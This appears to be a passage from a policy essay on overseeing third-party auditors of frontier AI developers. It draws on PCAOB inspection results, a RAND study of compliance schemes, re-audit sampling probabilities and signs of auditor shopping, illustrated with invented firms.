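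In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. The PCAOB is a private non-profit that registers auditors, writes auditing standards, inspects audit files and disciplines firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot punish the PCAOB for a harsh report by withholding money.

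### Are the latest inspection results too good?

PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often because they look risky, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that fail this test. The combined rate for the four largest firms rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

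The Big Four accounting firms' combined deficiency rate fell much further in the latest results, to 8 percent for 2025, according to Flook (2026) in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rate was 5 percent at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9 percent at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13 percent at KPMG. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in three of 64 Ernst & Young audits, down from 18 of 64 a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

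CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that random variation produced the four firms' improved inspection results at 1 in 14,000. But the calculation can't show whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. The post raises both possibilities and expresses hope that the PCAOB is studying what the firms changed.

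There is reason to be suspicious of the fall, because the PCAOB lost its leaders and part of its budget in the year to August 2026, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration (Ellis (2026) calls it "defanged"). In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. But the fall began in 2024, under the old leadership. Inspectors also had not stopped looking for problems, since they still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the 2025 audits they checked at BDO USA and Grant Thornton, the next two firms.

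The PCAOB could test whether its inspection standard had changed by giving a separate team a mix of 2024 and 2025 files, with the dates and earlier verdicts removed. If the team found that the 2025 audits were no better than the 2024 ones, the standard must have changed. An AI authority could set aside some audit files from the start and have new inspectors grade them every year.

Even an honestly reported deficiency rate is weak evidence of whether the public is safer. PCAOB (2026) cautions in its Deloitte report that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit industry, so this point favours its members, but it is correct. If Calder forgot to record 50 of its 500 tests, its file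 would be deficient even if the filter worked perfectly.

The PCAOB also keeps some criticisms secret. It may publish its concerns about a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months, as it explains in its KPMG report (PCAOB, 2026). In March 2026 it released further parts of an older report for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication encourages firms to fix problems, but clients may spend a year relying on an auditor whose faults they don't know about. Several new models could come out in that time, so an AI authority should tell affected developers at once and give auditors perhaps three months to fix the problems before publishing them.

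Despite its troubles, the PCAOB still inspects audits and publishes its findings. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent programme for inspecting brokers' auditors by early 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they checked in 2025.

The PCAOB's experience supports the proposal for a similar AI body, but that body would also need outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. Such analysis could reveal a decline at a politically weakened authority, if the analysts could see enough of the files and did not get most of their money from developers.

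### What sustained compliance elsewhere

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared American rules for protecting sensitive data and dangerous facilities. It found that a scheme needs clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, consequences for failure, and an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise. When one of these was weak, compliance was worse and security gaps were more frequent.

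| Scheme | How the overseer checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Mainly self-assessment at first, with few audits | Later audits found widespread violations; investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose substantially |
| Defence contractors' data | Contractors vouched for themselves | Audits in 2019 found missing basics, such as secure logins; many contractors now need an outside assessment |
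| Payment cards | Outside assessors and automated scans | Some scanners missed known weaknesses, and insecure companies received certificates |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | Outside assessors and government authorisation | Delays led some agencies to use services without authorisation |
| High-risk chemical plants | Government review of each plant's security plan | Officials left cybersecurity guidance unrevised for more than a decade; legal authority expired in 2023 |
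| Nuclear plants | Compulsory licence, regular reports and inspections | Inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious problems |

The evidence on self-assessment is the clearest. Hospitals and defence contractors both rated themselves much higher than independent checkers later did. The payment-card scheme had independent checks, but nobody had made sure the scanners worked. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an authority that licensed Calder without testing Calder's ability to get past a filter.

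Staffing matters as much as legal power. The office that enforces the patient-records rules covers more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators. Even a small office could visit every frontier AI developer, but it would need staff who understood what they saw. A programme can also end if Congress doesn't renew its authority, as the chemical-plant scheme shows.

Overseers in these schemes rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company a correction plan with a deadline, and the company took the plan seriously because it could lose a licence or a government contract. For Larkfield, a useful plan might allow two weeks to restore the filter for an exempted customer and require Calder to confirm the repair. Larkfield would have little reason to meet the deadline if nobody could penalise a delay.

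Mitch and colleagues caution that their cases cannot show which approach protects best, because little public data exists on how secure the companies in each scheme really were. The cases provide much more evidence about which schemes failed to find violations than about which ones prevented harm.

### Ten audits, two of them wrong

In a large sector, an overseer can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose auditors have wrongly passed 200 of 1,000 companies. If the overseer re-audits 30 companies at random, it has a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one error after checking only 3 percent of the companies.

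Now suppose that there are ten developers and that auditors have wrongly passed two, which is the same error rate. The authority re-audits three. To miss both errors, it must pick one of the eight sound audits, then one of the remaining seven out of nine, then one of the remaining six out of eight:

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.47

It therefore has a 53 percent chance of finding at least one of the two errors, even though it has repeated nearly a third of all the audits. Five re-audits raise that chance to 78 percent.

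This assumes that a re-audit always detects an error. The last column of the table instead assumes that each re-audit has a 70 percent chance of detecting one.

| Developers re-audited, out of ten | Finds at least one error | Covers both wrong audits | Finds at least one, if re-audits recognise 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 59% |
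| 8 | 98% | 62% | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The middle column matters most for catastrophic risk. Five re-audits will probably find an error, but they have only a 22 percent chance of covering both developers that should have failed. An authority that finds one error could re-audit all the remaining developers, but there is also a 22 percent chance that its sample contains no error, in which case it would have no reason to do so.

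The odds are worse if only one audit is wrong. Among eight developers, a sample of four has a 50 percent chance of including the faulty one, and even a sample of seven has only an 88 percent chance. In accounting, a sample can deter careless auditors, and each mistake that inspectors miss usually costs investors a limited amount, but in frontier AI the missed developer's model might help start an epidemic. To be more than 90 percent sure of covering a single error among eight developers, the authority has to re-audit all eight.

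Auditors are also hard to judge when they do few audits. The PCAOB can review 64 audits from one firm in a year. An AI auditor may have only three clients, and even if it had a 50 percent chance of wrongly passing each one, it would have a one in eight chance of making no mistakes that year. Comparing auditors would therefore require extra evidence, such as results from invented cases with planted faults or from two auditors testing the same filter.

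Re-auditing every developer in full is affordable but would strain the profession, because it would double the $8 million a year and the 20 people needed for the original audits. Repeating a quarter of the work at every developer would be cheaper and would need about five more people. The re-auditor would always repeat the tests of the most important safeguards, such as Larkfield's biological filter, and pick the other tests at random after the first auditor had finished. Faults outside those safeguards would still often be missed in any one year, but every developer's most dangerous capability would be checked a second time.

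The second auditor needs to use different methods. If Calder and its re-auditor both take their 500 requests from the same list, they will miss the same attack, and their agreement will make a weak filter look safe. In Gujarat, by contrast, using the same kind of instrument was an advantage.

### Noticing auditor shopping

Suppose Calder reports in March that Larkfield's filter is inadequate. In June Larkfield replaces Calder with Merrow, another invented firm with the same licence, and in September Merrow passes the filter. Larkfield may have been auditor shopping, choosing the assessor it expected to be most lenient. Or Merrow may have been cheaper, or Larkfield may have improved the filter.

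An authority could look for several signs:

- The developer changes auditors soon after an adverse report or a dispute over access.
- Developers that leave strict auditors keep choosing the same new one.
- The new auditor spends fewer hours, accepts a narrower scope or drops a difficult test.
- The verdict changes although the model and safeguards have not.

Statistics alone would rarely settle the question. If three developers left Calder and each picked one of the two other licensed firms at random, all three would choose Merrow one time in eight. Merrow's high pass rate would also be weak evidence, because if each developer had a 75 percent chance of passing with a competent auditor, that auditor would pass four out of four about a third of the time.

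A better, more direct test is for Merrow to run Calder's tests on both the new version of the filter and the version Calder examined, which the authority would need to keep. If Calder recorded 90 successful attacks on the old version and Merrow finds only three on it, the authority should ask why. If Merrow also finds about 90 on the old version but three on the new one, Larkfield probably improved its filter.

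Company auditing offers another simple safeguard. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with that auditor over accounting. The departing auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. An AI authority could require the same from Larkfield and Calder, with any dangerous technical details kept to a confidential version.

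Present laws offer little opportunity to shop between states, because only Illinois makes audits compulsory. The risk would grow if states accepted each other's licences. A weak auditor rejected by California could then get a licence in a more lenient state and return to audit Californian developers. States could watch for this by sharing rejected applications, disciplinary records and audit results, and by having auditors from another state re-audit some developers.

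The FRONTIER Act would prevent some of this by having one federal office license all adequacy assessors, but developers could still choose among them. The Government Accountability Office would have to report annually on the number, capacity and independence of licensed assessors, and on barriers to entry and other obstacles to a competitive market. It would also have to recommend legal or policy changes to help keep assessors independent.

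The bill does not mention auditor shopping. The Office could treat it as a threat to independence, but the bill does not require it to count how often developers change assessors or to compare the verdicts before and after a change. The Office also would not have to study the annual compliance auditors, who need no licence and would be the easiest to shop among. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment, when there might be no finished assessments to examine.

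The Under Secretary would be better placed to notice a pattern, because developers would have to send her the names of the assessor and its lead partner after each assessment. She could also make a rule requiring more information, such as an explanation from every developer that changes assessors and a statement from the old assessor. She could order a repeat assessment whenever a developer left an assessor that had criticised it.
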